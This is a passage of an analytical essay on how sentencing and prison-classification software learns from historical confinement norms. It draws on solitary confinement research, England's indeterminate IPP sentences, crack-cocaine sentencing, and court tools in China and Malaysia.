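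Michigan is also adding high-security beds, including more than 400 in new units for Level IV and for "Level V/Segregation" that are due by 2030, according to *Michigan Department of Corrections to add over 800 high-security beds* (Dailey, 2026). If officials fill every new bed with the next-highest-scoring prisoners, the cut-off for strict custody will fall even if nobody has become more dangerous.

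### What a 30% improvement could mean

The department has not published a basis for the 30% figure, which could describe very different improvements. Researchers often measure a risk score by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who became violent above one who did not. A coin toss scores 0.50 and a perfect tool scores 1.00. If Michigan's current tool scored 0.60, a 30% rise in the whole score would take it to 0.78, a major improvement. A 30% rise in just the 0.10 above chance would take it to 0.63.

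Even a large improvement would leave many false alarms, because recorded assaults are fairly rare. Michigan had 882 in 2025 among about 32,000 prisoners. Suppose that a different prisoner committed each assault, and that the tenth of prisoners the old tool rated riskiest, 3,200 people, included half of the assailants. About 14% of that group would have assaulted someone. If the new tool's riskiest tenth included 30% more assailants, the share would rise to about 18%, and more than four in five people in the group would still have assaulted nobody.

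Researchers have tested classification tools in other states. Long (2020), a dissertation at the University of Cincinnati, compared a risk tool with Ohio's official placements for 32,433 prisoners. The University of New Mexico studied the validity of that state's classification forms. According to the *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population*, the study recommended dropping factors that did not predict serious violence and giving more points for youth. Michigan could publish a similar study before it extends the pilot.

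### What isolation does to people

In the largest study of what happens after release, *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release* (2019), Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues followed 229,274 people who left North Carolina prisons between 2000 and 2015. Those who had spent any time in restrictive housing were 24% more likely to die within a year of release than those who had not. They were 78% more likely to die by suicide and 54% more likely to die by homicide. In the first two weeks, they were more than twice as likely to die of an opioid overdose.

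These figures are relative, so if 10 in every 1,000 people would otherwise die in their first year after release, a 24% increase means two or three more deaths. The study also doesn't prove that isolation caused the deaths. Prisons isolate people who are more often mentally ill, addicted or violent, and such people would probably die sooner anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, such as age and earlier imprisonment, but records omit many others. The risk was even higher among people who had spent more than 14 days in a row in isolation, which is consistent with isolation causing deaths but would also be true if prisons isolated the most troubled people for the longest.

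Research on self-harm is also hard to interpret. *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba et al., 2014) examined 244,699 stays in New York City's jails. The 7.3% of stays that involved solitary confinement accounted for just over half of all acts of self-harm. Some people may have hurt themselves to get out of isolation, which would complicate a purely medical explanation but would not suggest that isolation is harmless.

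The best evidence for doubting that isolation damages everyone comes from a study in Colorado. Researchers gave psychological tests to about 250 men over a year and, contrary to their expectations, found that those in administrative segregation generally did not get worse. Critics objected that the tests relied heavily on the men's own reports and that some men in the comparison group also spent time in isolation. The study also followed too few people to show much about rare outcomes such as suicide.

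It is also unclear how much isolation improves safety. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Rethinking Restrictive Housing* cites a 2016 report from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, that questioned whether isolation achieves its aim of keeping prisons safe and orderly. A prisoner alone in a cell has fewer chances to attack anyone, but it is uncertain how he will behave afterwards and whether the threat of isolation deters others.

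### The dispute over a 15-day limit

Prison staff draw on experience when they defend isolation. If a man has stabbed two people on his wing and threatens to stab a third, officers have to move him that night, because the people living and working near him have a right to safety too. Someone who has killed a cellmate may need separate housing for a long time. An opponent of solitary confinement can accept all this and still ask why separation must mean almost no human contact.

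The Mandela Rules allow solitary confinement only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and for as short a time as possible, and they prohibit it beyond 15 days in a row. The United Nations General Assembly adopted them unanimously in 2015, but they do not bind American prisons. New York put the 15-day limit into law with the Humane Alternatives to Long-Term Solitary Confinement Act (HALT), which took effect in 2022. HALT also prohibits more than 20 days in any 60, and it defines solitary confinement as more than 17 hours a day in a cell. It bans solitary confinement entirely for some groups, including people under 22 or over 54. People who need longer separation go to special units, where they must have at least seven hours a day out of their cells.

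In February 2025, prison officers across New York began a three-week strike that was illegal under state law. They wanted the state to repeal HALT, which they blamed for rising violence, and they complained of staff shortages and forced overtime. The governor sent in the National Guard. The state agreed to suspend parts of the act for 90 days and dismissed about 2,000 officers who did not return to work.

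Recorded assaults rose after HALT took effect, but they had already been rising for years and prisons were losing staff, so the trend alone cannot show how much the law contributed. Supporters of HALT add that the special units can hardly work without enough staff. Still, the officers' fear was real, and a limit on isolation is likely to fail if the prison has no other safe place for a violent prisoner.

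Because prison systems disagree about how long people may be isolated, developers have no neutral record to train software on. Months of isolation would look ordinary in Michigan files from 2020, but in files from a New York prison that followed HALT, the sixteenth day would be a violation.

### A model that counts only assaults

Suppose a prison asks a developer for a model that recommends housing that minimizes recorded assaults by prisoners. In the invented example below, isolation cuts each prisoner's chance of assaulting someone by 90%. An assault counts as 10 units of harm and a year of isolation as 2.

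| Chance of an assault in a year, general population | Same chance in isolation | Harm prevented by isolation | Choice if only assaults count | Choice if isolation counts as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4.5 | Isolate | Isolate |
| 10% | 1% | 0.9 | Isolate | Do not isolate |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.09 | Isolate | Do not isolate |

If only assaults count, isolation is the better choice even for the third prisoner, who would commit an average of one assault per century. The model would therefore recommend isolating every prisoner until the cells were full. Recorded assaults would fall by up to 90%, which would look like a great success in the prison's reports. That figure would not include a suicide attempt in an isolation cell or an overdose two weeks after release.

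Counting the harm of isolation changes the result. If isolation counts as a harm of 2 and an assault as 10, and isolation prevents 90% of assaults, the prison should isolate someone only if his chance of an assault is above 2/(0.9 × 10), or about 22%. If an officer counts a stabbing as 50 instead, the cut-off falls to about 4%.

The model's recommendation also depends on which options the developer gives it. A small, well-staffed unit, for example, could cut the first prisoner's chance of an assault from 50% to 15% while doing him only 0.5 units of harm. It would prevent 3.5 units of harm, for a net benefit of 3. Isolation prevents 4.5 units but does him 2 units of harm, for a net benefit of 2.5. The unit is therefore better even for the most dangerous man in the table, but the model can't recommend it if the developer offered only "general population" and "isolation."

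A model that only predicts assaults has the same gap in its data as a bail model. If the records include people in isolation, it may learn that the men staff feared most rarely attacked anyone. A developer could use their conduct before isolation instead, but then a man who has changed while isolated could not show it.

### Records made in isolation

Segregation also produces misconduct records. Officers closely watch and control what the prisoner does, so there are many orders to refuse. He may cover his cell window or refuse to return a food tray, offenses that would not come up in a dormitory. Worsening mental health may also lead a prisoner to break more rules.

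Suppose a classification form adds two points for each violation in the past year and assigns anyone with six points to the highest custody level. A man has four points, from a fight and one earlier violation. While isolated for the fight, he refuses an order to uncover his window, which raises his score to six. He leaves isolation for the highest custody level, where another violation may send him back. At his next review, the form shows three violations but not that the last one happened in isolation. Refusing orders may be informative wherever it happens, but a developer should test whether violations in isolation predict violence outside it before giving them the same points as other violations.

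Real-time data could speed up this cycle, because a new violation could raise someone's level within days. It could also help a man who has calmed down and would otherwise wait months for his annual review. Which effect is larger will depend partly on whether the system checks for reasons to lower someone's level as thoroughly as for reasons to raise it.

Earlier isolation can also directly affect a person's placement. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Inmate Classification Responsibilities and Policies* tells staff to put new arrivals whom the jail previously classified as restricted housing into administrative segregation until someone reviews them. This may be a sensible precaution for a night or two, but if a developer used the resulting placements as training labels, the model would learn to treat past isolation as a reason for more isolation.

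A strict security level may also cause harm that misconduct records don't show. California officials randomly assigned 561 men whose scores called for Level III, a fairly secure level, to either Level III or Level I prisons. Gaes and Camp reported in *Unintended Consequences* (2009) that the two groups had about the same level of misconduct in prison, but the men sent to Level III returned to prison at a 31% higher rate after release. The experiment did not involve solitary confinement or the most dangerous prisoners, but it suggests that some people classified for strict custody could safely be held in less strict conditions.

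### Whether any system recommends isolation

No public document appears to show deployed software recommending solitary confinement for particular prisoners. Prisons publish little about their tools, so this is weak evidence that no deployed software does so.

California prisons once used a paper checklist to decide whom to isolate, and software could apply the same checklist to many more people. Until a legal settlement in 2015, officials could classify a prisoner as a gang member based on three pieces of evidence, such as a tattoo or an informant's statement, and then isolate him indefinitely, even if he had not attacked anyone. By 2012, more than 500 men had spent over ten years in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay prison under this system.

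Prisons can also use predictions to keep people out of isolation. Labrecque, a criminologist, designed a tool that identifies high-risk prisoners when they arrive so that staff can offer them treatment before they hurt anyone. He argues that it can reduce isolation and make prisons safer. But the tool would produce a list of the people most likely to be violent, and an official with empty segregation cells could repurpose that list to choose whom to isolate, much as Louisiana repurposed TIGER.

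## Indefinite sentences in England and Wales, later judged unjust

The confinement norms described so far still have official defenders, so people can reasonably disagree about whether they are unjust. Between 2005 and 2012, judges in England and Wales passed sentences of imprisonment for public protection (IPP), which could keep people in prison long after they had served their punishment because of what they might do next. Even David Blunkett, the Labour home secretary who introduced the sentence, has called it the "biggest regret" of his time in government, according to the Law Gazette. A model trained on sentencing decisions from England in those years would have learned to recommend IPP.

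### How the sentence worked

John Thomas, lord chief justice from 2013 to 2017, explains in The Independent how the sentence worked (*Indefinite jail terms are indefensible*). The judge set a minimum term, or "tariff", at half the fixed sentence the crime would otherwise have received. After serving it, the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board decided that the public no longer needed protection from him.

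Most people with fixed sentences left prison automatically at the halfway point. If a crime deserved four years, a man with a fixed sentence left after two, whatever anyone thought of his risk, while a man with an IPP could only begin asking for release at that point. If the Board released him, he remained on licence, so he had to obey conditions and officials could return him to prison. He could not ask the Board to end the licence for ten years.

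The sentence came into force in April 2005. It applied to people convicted of a serious violent or sexual offence whom the judge considered dangerous, meaning that they posed a significant risk of causing serious harm by further offending. But the judge often had little discretion. If an adult offender had an earlier conviction for any of about 150 listed offences, which ranged from manslaughter to affray, the judge had to assume that the offender was dangerous unless this would be unreasonable. A judge who found someone dangerous had to impose an IPP unless the case called for a life sentence.

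In July 2008, Parliament removed the assumption and let judges choose whether to pass an IPP. It also restricted the sentence, in most cases, to crimes that deserved a tariff of at least two years. These changes slowed growth in the number of IPP prisoners awaiting their first release, from about 1,480 a year between June 2005 and June 2008 to about 400 a year over the next four years, according to yearly counts in the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026). Releases were also increasing, so new sentences fell by less than this growth did.

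Parliament abolished the IPP in 2012, but only for people convicted from December of that year. People already serving one kept it. A man convicted of robbery in January 2013 could therefore not receive an IPP, which has no end date, although he could have if convicted two months earlier.

### How many people it still holds

Thomas writes that over 6,000 people received an IPP. That is probably too low, since an official letter published by UK Parliament reports that over 6,000 were in custody at the peak in 2012, when some had already left. The Prison Reform Trust's *Modest but welcome progress in the long journey for IPP reform* describes 1,742 people as about one in five of everyone who ever received the sentence, which implies a total of roughly 8,700.

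By 30 September 2026, 832 people serving these sentences had never been released on licence. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) reports another 1,415 who were back in prison on recall on 30 June. Of the never-released prisoners who had passed their tariff, about eight in ten had done so at least ten years earlier. Thomas mentions one person with a nine-month tariff who had served 20 years.

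Courts imposed IPPs for crimes that varied widely in severity. Nation.Cymru's *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences* describes Tracey Connelly, who received one for causing or allowing the death of her 17-month-old son, who had suffered more than 50 injuries. It also describes Ashley Pymont, who at 18 threatened someone with a knife at a bus stop and demanded 30p. He was still in prison 20 years later, when the Court of Appeal replaced his IPP with a three-year sentence.

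The Independent's *Secret prison documents shows government plan to tackle IPP scandal will fail* links the sentence to almost 100 suicides in prison. Alex Norris, the justice secretary, told MPs in September 2026 that some prisoners had taken their own lives with no end to their sentence in sight. The total alone does not prove that the sentence caused the deaths. The ministry's yearly counts add up to about 69,000 prisoner-years for people awaiting a first release, so 100 deaths would be at most 1.5 per 1,000 prisoners a year, and fewer once recalled prisoners are included. The rate for all prisoners in England and Wales has been roughly one per 1,000 in recent years. But suicide risk is highest early in custody, and most IPP prisoners passed that stage long ago, so one would expect their rate to be below average.

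At the end of 2024, 233 people with IPPs were in secure hospitals for mental illness, about one for every 11 in prison, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *HMPPS report reveals recalled IPP prisoners spend significantly longer in prison*. The Independent's *The nightmarish catch-22 at the heart of a burning injustice* describes Thomas White, who received an IPP for stealing a mobile phone and set fire to himself in prison. Staff moved him to a hospital after 13 years, but he has been told he will return to prison, still without a release date, once his condition stabilizes.

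### Proving that one is safe

Risk assessments influenced both sentencing and release. Before sentencing, a probation officer often wrote a report on the defendant's risk. In prison, staff used a structured questionnaire, the Offender Assessment System, to record the problems thought to have led to his crimes, such as drug use or poor control of his temper, and to decide which courses he should take. The Parole Board then considered the reports and whether he had completed the courses.

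But many prisoners could not get onto the courses. Some tariffs were so short that they expired before a place became free, and prisons had planned for far fewer IPP prisoners than the courts sent them. A man could therefore reach the end of his tariff without a chance to collect the evidence he needed for release. Three such men took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. In *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the court ruled that their detention after the tariff had been arbitrary, and so unlawful, until the prison service took steps to give them access to suitable courses. The court did not condemn the sentence itself, and accepted that a state may hold dangerous people indefinitely to protect the public, provided that they have a real opportunity to change.

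Completing a course was also uncertain evidence that a prisoner was safe. In 2017 the Ministry of Justice withdrew its main prison course for sex offenders, after its own evaluation found that 10% of the men who had taken it committed another sexual offence, compared with 8% of similar men who had not. The difference was small and the men had not been assigned to the course at random, so the course may not have made anyone more likely to reoffend. But the evaluation found no sign that it had made them safer, although officials had for years treated completing it as progress.

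Time in prison can also make a person look more dangerous. A prisoner who despairs of release may stop cooperating with staff, take drugs or hurt himself, and an assessor may reasonably see this as a sign of instability. Nicholas Bidar, whose eight-year tariff had expired in 2017, told a public parole hearing in 2024 that every day was "torture". The Parole Board refused to release him because it was not satisfied that the public would be safe. His despair is understandable, and so is the Board's caution, because he had committed a string of robberies and used a gun to resist arrest.

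Recall also depends on assessments. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prisoners* (2026), probation staff recall someone with an IPP when they judge that his risk has grown too great to manage and have evidence that he is behaving as he did around the time of his original crime. He need not have committed a new crime. Recalls may well prevent serious crimes but, as with detention before trial, nobody can check how often.

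In the House of Lords, Baroness Blower asked why IPP prisoners must go to such lengths to prove they are safe when people imprisoned for similar offenses need not. The minister, Lord Timpson, replied that the Parole Board were the experts and that their release tests were "robust and fair" (Parallel Parliament's *IPP Sentences Debate* (2025)). This does not answer her objection, because even a perfectly accurate test would be unfair if the state applied it to only one of two people who had done the same thing.

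### From refusal to a promise of abolition

In 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee called the sentence "irredeemably flawed" and asked the government to have everyone still serving it resentenced, according to the Prison Reform Trust's *Sentencing and the use of custody*. The Conservative government refused in 2023, arguing that resentencing would free people whom the Parole Board had found unsafe, many without supervision. Later that year Alice Jill Edwards, the United Nations special rapporteur on torture, urged Britain to review the sentences and said they had become cruel, inhuman and degrading for many prisoners.

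Labour kept the same position after it took office in 2024. "We cannot take any steps that would put the public at risk," its minister told the Lords in September 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *IPP Sentences* (2025). Taken literally, this means detaining anyone who poses any risk at all. The Parole Board is less strict in practice and released 154 people for the first time in a recent year. But its test covers public protection and leaves out D, the harm detention does to the prisoner, so the Board has no reason to treat someone 15 years past a nine-month tariff differently from someone a week past it.

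The Howard League, a penal reform charity, proposed a compromise that Thomas put to Parliament. The charity's *Expert working group publishes proposals to end the detention of people* proposed requiring the Board to give each prisoner a release date within two years and state what must happen first to make release safe. The government rejected Thomas's version, which included extra safeguards for the most difficult cases. Government projections, which The Independent obtained through a freedom of information request, suggested that at least 520 people would still be awaiting their first release in March 2030.

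Parliament's changes mostly helped people outside prison. The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 cut the wait for a licence review from ten years to three, and licences now end automatically if the person then avoids recall for two more years. The Act ended 1,742 licences on a single day in November 2024. The Sentencing Act 2026 reduced the wait to two years, starting on 1 June 2026 (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Lord Timpson, Minister for Prisons, Probation and Reducing Reoffending* (2026)).

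On 30 August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end IPP sentences before the next election. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes*, calls it deeply unjust that some people remain locked up after nearly 20 years while many serious criminals convicted recently could serve less time. Another motive was overcrowding, which releasing some IPP prisoners would help to relieve, according to *Conservatives warn dangerous criminals could be released under UK's early-release scheme* (Bir, 2026). The Conservative justice spokesman, Nick Timothy, objected that Burnham was keeping one group of dangerous prisoners in prison by releasing another.

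After the promise, The Justice Gap's *'Twenty years of damage'* reported that the government had not yet explained how it would decide individual cases. Some prisoners will be dangerous by any standard, and a few may be more dangerous than when they arrived. Timothy's worry is therefore a good reason to plan releases carefully, but it does not justify holding everyone else.

### A thought experiment: a model from 2012 in a court of 2013

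Suppose a developer collects every sentence passed for a violent or sexual offense between April 2005 and November 2012. Each file contains the crime, the defendant's age and record, the probation officer's view of his risk, and the sentence. The developer trains a model to predict the sentence, and a court begins using it for advice in January 2013. This model is hypothetical, and no English court is known to have used it.

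The first defendant is a 22-year-old man who robbed a stranger of a phone. He has one earlier conviction, for affray, and the judge thinks the robbery deserves three years. In 2006 the affray would have obliged the judge to assume that the man was dangerous, and the man would probably have received an IPP with a tariff of 18 months. In 2009 he would not have received an IPP because the tariff was under two years. In 2013 he should get three years and leave prison after 18 months.

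The model's advice depends on how the developer recorded the old IPP sentences. The table is based on the assumption that the model learned mostly from the cases of robbers sentenced before the 2008 change.

| How the developer records an IPP | Advice for the phone robber | Would the judge see a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| As an IPP | An IPP with a tariff of 18 months | Yes, because the sentence no longer exists |
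| As the nearest sentence still available | An extended sentence | Only if she checks whether he qualifies |
| As the time served so far | 14 years | Probably, because it is so long |
| As twice the tariff | Three years | No, and the advice is sound |

The extended sentence in the second row replaced the IPP. It requires a larger share of the term to be served in prison than an ordinary sentence does, followed by extra time on licence, but Russell Webster notes that this licence has an end. In the third row, a man given an IPP in January 2006 was still in prison in January 2013. He had served seven years, as long as someone released halfway through a fixed 14-year sentence.

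The first error is the easiest to catch, but correcting it could produce the second. A developer who learns that the IPP has been abolished may just replace it in the permitted options with the closest remaining sentence. The new advice would look up to date but still depend on thousands of findings that people were dangerous, many of which judges made because the law required them to assume it.

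### Which data would reveal the error

Developers usually test a model on cases they kept out of its training. If this developer set aside a random fifth of the files, the model could score very well, because the judges in those cases had followed the same law. A high score would show only that the model had learned that law. It would be more useful to train the model on sentences from before July 2008 and test it on later ones. The model would recommend too many IPPs, and the developer would have to ask why. Bail tools can go out of date because people's behavior changes, but this model would go out of date because the law changed, even if defendants behaved as before.

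Testing by date would still show only that judges had begun to use the sentence less, not that it was unjust. The developer would learn more by comparing tariffs with time served. By June 2013, 5,618 people were still waiting for their first release, and many had passed their tariffs. But a file that ends on the day of sentencing doesn't record time served, so a man with a nine-month tariff would appear to have received a short sentence.

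Reoffending figures would have the same gap as bail data, because they leave out everyone still in prison. Recalls could even mislead the developer, because if the label is "returned to prison", a man recalled without a new crime would count as proof that the original judge was right about him.

The best comparison would be with similar people sentenced shortly before April 2005, who were released on a fixed date whatever their assessed risk. Suppose that 100 of them matched the phone robber and that 10 committed a serious violent crime within five years. Real figures would give a rough estimate of how many people the IPP was holding unnecessarily, but they would not settle whether it is right to hold 90 men who would not commit such a crime to stop the 10 who would. The sentencing files would not include deaths and hospital transfers, though a developer could add them by requesting the prison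 service's records.

Some of the sentences were also legally wrong, which the files would not have shown. Niki Haycock received an IPP in 2006 for offenses that the IPP law did not cover. *Flaw in the IPP system* (Rozenberg, 2026) reports that the error was not corrected until the Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026, after he had spent nearly 18 years too long in prison. One such case would hardly affect a model, but a repeated mistake would. The Justice Gap's *Appeal judges overturn six indeterminate sentences* describes a mistake of this kind. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, found that judges may have given too little weight to the youth and immaturity of several defendants, and it was reviewing more than 150 other cases. A model fitted to the original sentences would have learned the same mistake more than a decade before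 the appeals exposed it.

The files would not show whether judges agreed with the IPPs they passed. Lord Woolf, the lord chief justice when Blunkett proposed the sentence, tried to talk him out of it, and until 2008 judges often had to pass an IPP even when they considered it excessive. A developer might say that a model trained on these files had learned from the wisdom of experienced judges, even though much of what it learned was a requirement set by Parliament that many of those judges disliked.

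A good defense of using the model in 2007 would be that it did what the law required when judges passed those sentences, and that software which ignored an elected Parliament would be worse. That defense would not justify using it in 2013, after Parliament had changed its mind.

### Crack and powder cocaine

Legislators only partly corrected one norm in American drug law. In 1986 Congress set a five-year minimum prison sentence for dealing 5 grams of crack cocaine or 500 grams of powder cocaine, a 100-to-1 ratio between two forms of the same drug. Legislators believed that crack was more addictive and brought more violence, and it was doing real damage in American cities. But most of the people sentenced for crack in federal courts were Black, and the evidence never supported a difference anywhere near that large. In 1995 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines,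 proposed treating the two forms equally by weight, but Congress rejected the idea.

The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the five-year threshold for crack to 28 grams, which reduced the ratio to about 18 to 1. As with the abolition of the IPP, people already sentenced did not benefit at first. The First Step Act of 2018 let many of them ask a judge for a shorter sentence under the 2010 rule, though the judge could refuse.

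A model trained on US federal sentences from before 2010 would have learned to treat possession of 5 grams of crack much like possession of half a kilogram of powder cocaine. Judges would not have had to reject its advice as legally impossible, as they would a recommendation for an IPP in 2013, because five years in prison remained an ordinary sentence. Retraining the model on later cases would bring it into line with the new law, but it would still treat crack far more harshly than powder.

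## Software that steers judges towards usual sentences

Courts in China and Malaysia use software that compares a new case with old ones and shows the judge the usual sentence. Officials there want the software to reproduce the norm, because they see large differences between judges' sentences as an injustice. American bail and parole scores, by contrast, absorb confinement norms partly by accident, through their labels and cut-offs.

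### Like judgments in like cases

Chinese criminal law sets a minimum and a maximum prison term for each offense, and the range can be wide. People who commit similar crimes may therefore receive very different sentences depending on the court, and the public can now see this because many judgments are online. During reforms between 2014 and 2017, the Supreme People's Court promoted a policy of keeping a judge's criteria consistent with those in earlier cases, as China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019) describes it.

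In 2018 the court introduced a system that searches for past judgments with features in common, such as "theft" and "confession". Lu Xu's *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (2025) examined more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and found that a mandatory search for similar cases had given past decisions much wider influence. Shanghai's "206" system suggests whether to detain a suspect and predicts the sentence, according to a blog at the University of Cologne.

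Once software has found similar cases, it can easily suggest a sentencing range and detect departures from it. Suppose it finds 200 similar theft cases, 180 of which led to sentences of 8 to 16 months. It can show the judge that range and warn her if she enters a sentence outside it, such as 6 or 20 months. A real system may define a departure differently.

China has no law specifically about AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The main guidance is *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Supreme People's Court, 2022). The Opinions forbid AI from replacing a judge, however advanced it becomes, and allow any user to decline its help. They also call for software that finds similar cases, to make judgments more uniform, and for warnings when a judgment deviates from the norm. The Opinions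 list these warnings under court management, next to controls on corruption, so a judge who ignores the software's advice may still trigger a warning to her superiors.

The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, describes a stricter rule that requires judges who reject the system's advice to justify this in writing in the case file. The Opinions contain no such rule. It is fair to ask judges for reasons, but requiring them only for unusual sentences gives busy judges an incentive to choose the usual one. American immigration officers seldom departed from their tool's recommendations when doing so required a supervisor's agreement.

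*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) describes the Shenzhen Intermediate Court as the first to bring language models into judges' decisions on a large scale. The court's system supports 85 steps of its work and covers almost all civil and commercial cases, but this does not show that it recommends prison terms. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) reports that the court handled far more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and that under its guidelines AI should not replace judges. The article adds that China lacks uniform national standards for such tools, which could widen the regional differences that the similar-case policy is meant to reduce.

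### How a model learns the usual term

The clearest public account of how a model can learn to predict prison terms in Chinese criminal cases comes from a research contest, described in *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018). The researchers started with 5.7 million criminal documents published by the Supreme People's Court. They kept judgments with a single defendant and dropped rare charges, which left 2,676,075 cases. The model receives the court's description of the facts and learns to predict the charge, the relevant articles of law and the prison term. In one case, a defendant named Hu got 12 months for intentional injury.

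The facts and the sentence come from the same document. A judge who thought a defendant's poverty was irrelevant may have left it out, so it would be missing from the model's data.

*Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, in which more than 200 teams submitted models. Simple formulas that predicted the number of months directly did badly, so most teams divided prison terms into intervals, such as 7 to 12 months, and trained a model to give each interval a probability. A common training penalty for each case is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the interval containing the judge's actual sentence. The penalty is 1.61 when q is 0.2 and 0.69 when q is 0.5. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over 1.7 million cases. The only target is the judge's actual sentence, so the model learns to predict excessive sentences in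 the same way as fair ones.

### A shorter sentence as an error

The organizers scored each predicted term by its distance from the real one:

d = |log(t + 1) − log(m + 1)|,

where t is the judge's term in months and m is the model's. A prediction earns 1 point if d is at most 0.2. It earns 0.8 if d is at most 0.4, and so on down in steps of 0.2, until it earns nothing if d is above 1. The final score is the average over all cases, which the results show on a scale of 0 to 100.

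Suppose that Hu was 18, had no record and had paid the victim's medical bills, and that a later generation of judges would think six months was plenty. The table shows how several predictions score against his real sentence of 12 months. The scores use natural logarithms, since the paper does not give the base.

| Predicted term | Distance d | Points |
|---|---|---|
| No prison | 2.56 | 0 |
| 3 months | 1.18 | 0 |
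| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.4 |
| 12 months | 0 | 1.0 |
| 18 months | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| 24 months | 0.65 | 0.4 |

The model that recommends six months gets half as many points as the one that recommends 18, though both are six months from the real sentence. This happens because logarithms compare terms by their ratio, so halving a sentence counts about as much as doubling it. Researchers often use logarithms for prison terms because a few terms are very long, and a six-month error does matter more in a one-year sentence than in a ten-year one. But any measure of closeness to the real sentence, with or without logarithms, would count the six-month term as a mistake. The model also cannot recommend that Hu compensate the victim instead, because it must answer with a number of months.

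Software that predicts the likely sentence, even an unjust one, can help a lawyer tell a client what to expect. Zhong and colleagues hope such systems will also serve judges as a reference, and a judge who uses a prediction that way may treat it as a recommendation, even though the contest asked for predictions rather than advice.

The best teams scored about 78 on prison terms, the hardest of the contest's three tasks. Near misses earned partial credit, so a model that was slightly wrong in every case could score 80. One team, named after a similar-case guidance project at the Anhui High Court, scored 72. Court products may use other scoring formulas, but any developer who tests them against past sentences will face the same problem. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on Chinese cases and found that more accurate predictions were associated with more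 bias, perhaps because the real sentences were biased.

### The tool in Sabah and Sarawak

Sabah and Sarawak are the two Malaysian states on Borneo. Their courts worked with Sarawak Information Systems, a state-owned company, to build a tool that recommends sentences based on local cases from 2014 to 2019. SoyaCincau (2020) reported that the tool at first covered only rape and drug possession. David Wong, then chief judge of the two states, said that people everywhere complain about inconsistent sentences and ask why one offender gets a year while another pays only a fine.

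A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, first used the tool on 19 February 2020. It recommended nine months for Christopher Divingson Mainol, who had 0.16 grams of methamphetamine, and she gave him nine months (Gempak's *Malaysian judiciary makes history using artificial intelligence*). For Denis Modili, who had 0.01 grams, it recommended ten months. She gave him 12 to deter others, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026). Something else about Modili, such as an earlier conviction, may explain why the tool recommended a longer term for him when he had a sixteenth of the drug.

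Hamid Ismail, who defended both men, objected that the court should consider only the material before it, and feared that a recommendation might influence the magistrate (New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020)). The magistrate replied that the tool would help her decide, using the arguments of both sides and the database of earlier cases. In *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022), Ismail also calls the tool unconstitutional because the Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for it. He warns that it "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its advice without question.

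The magistrate's answer does not fully meet the first objection. If the prosecutor cited a precedent, Ismail could show how that case differed from his client's, but a recommendation drawn from hundreds of unnamed cases gives him little to dispute. The constitutional objection seems weaker, because judges consult many things that no code mentions.

The company removed race from the formula to reduce bias. When courts on the Malaysian mainland began introducing the tool in 2021, magistrates entered the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and record, and the amount of any drug. A recommendation based on occupation or marital status could still treat ethnic groups differently if the groups tend to have different jobs or family circumstances. The Oxford institute reports that the tool still drew its recommendations from cases in Sabah and Sarawak. Magistrates in Kuala Lumpur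 were therefore given the sentencing habits of judges in two states as their reference.

Judges have often disagreed with the tool. Chandran cites an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, which found that judges followed its recommendation in a third of the cases examined. Some gave lighter sentences because of mitigating facts, and others gave heavier ones because they thought the suggested sentence was too weak a deterrent. In a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the tool proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. But in 2025 the High Court in Sandakan upheld a ten-month sentence that the tool had recommended for 0.07 grams of methamphetamine. The defendant had argued that it was excessive, but the court said the magistrate had considered everything relevant.

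### The case for conformity

If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances and one gets a year in prison while the other pays a fine, at least one of them has good reason to complain. The difference may come from the judge assigned to each case, which neither defendant controls. Software can show a judge that her sentences are unusual, which she might never discover from her own cases alone. A defense lawyer can use the same comparison to argue that a proposed sentence is too long, so keeping to usual sentences protects some defendants from harsh judges.

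Consistency may also help to expose corruption. A judge who takes a bribe to shorten a sentence may leave an unusually short sentence in the records, and software can check far more cases than a human inspector. A careful judge could avoid detection by also changing the facts, for example by recording a smaller theft so that the short sentence looks normal. The check would still catch less careful judges, and it might deter others.

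Software that steers judges towards usual sentences can also restrain those who are crueler or more prejudiced than their colleagues, an advantage that critics of AI sometimes overlook. It may restrain wiser judges too, but anyone who wants software to encourage departures from the norm has to explain how it would encourage only the good ones.

### When the average becomes a target

A usual sentence is only what judges have tended to impose. When a commission writes sentencing guidelines, as in Virginia, people can ask for its reasons and its members can change a range they think is too high. An average changes only if judges start sentencing differently, and warnings about deviation discourage them from doing so. Charles Hector Fernandez, a Malaysian human rights lawyer, told Chandran that sentences vary with changing times and public opinion. A tool trained on cases from 2014 to 2019 will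 be slow to reflect such changes, especially if its later data come from judges who followed its advice.

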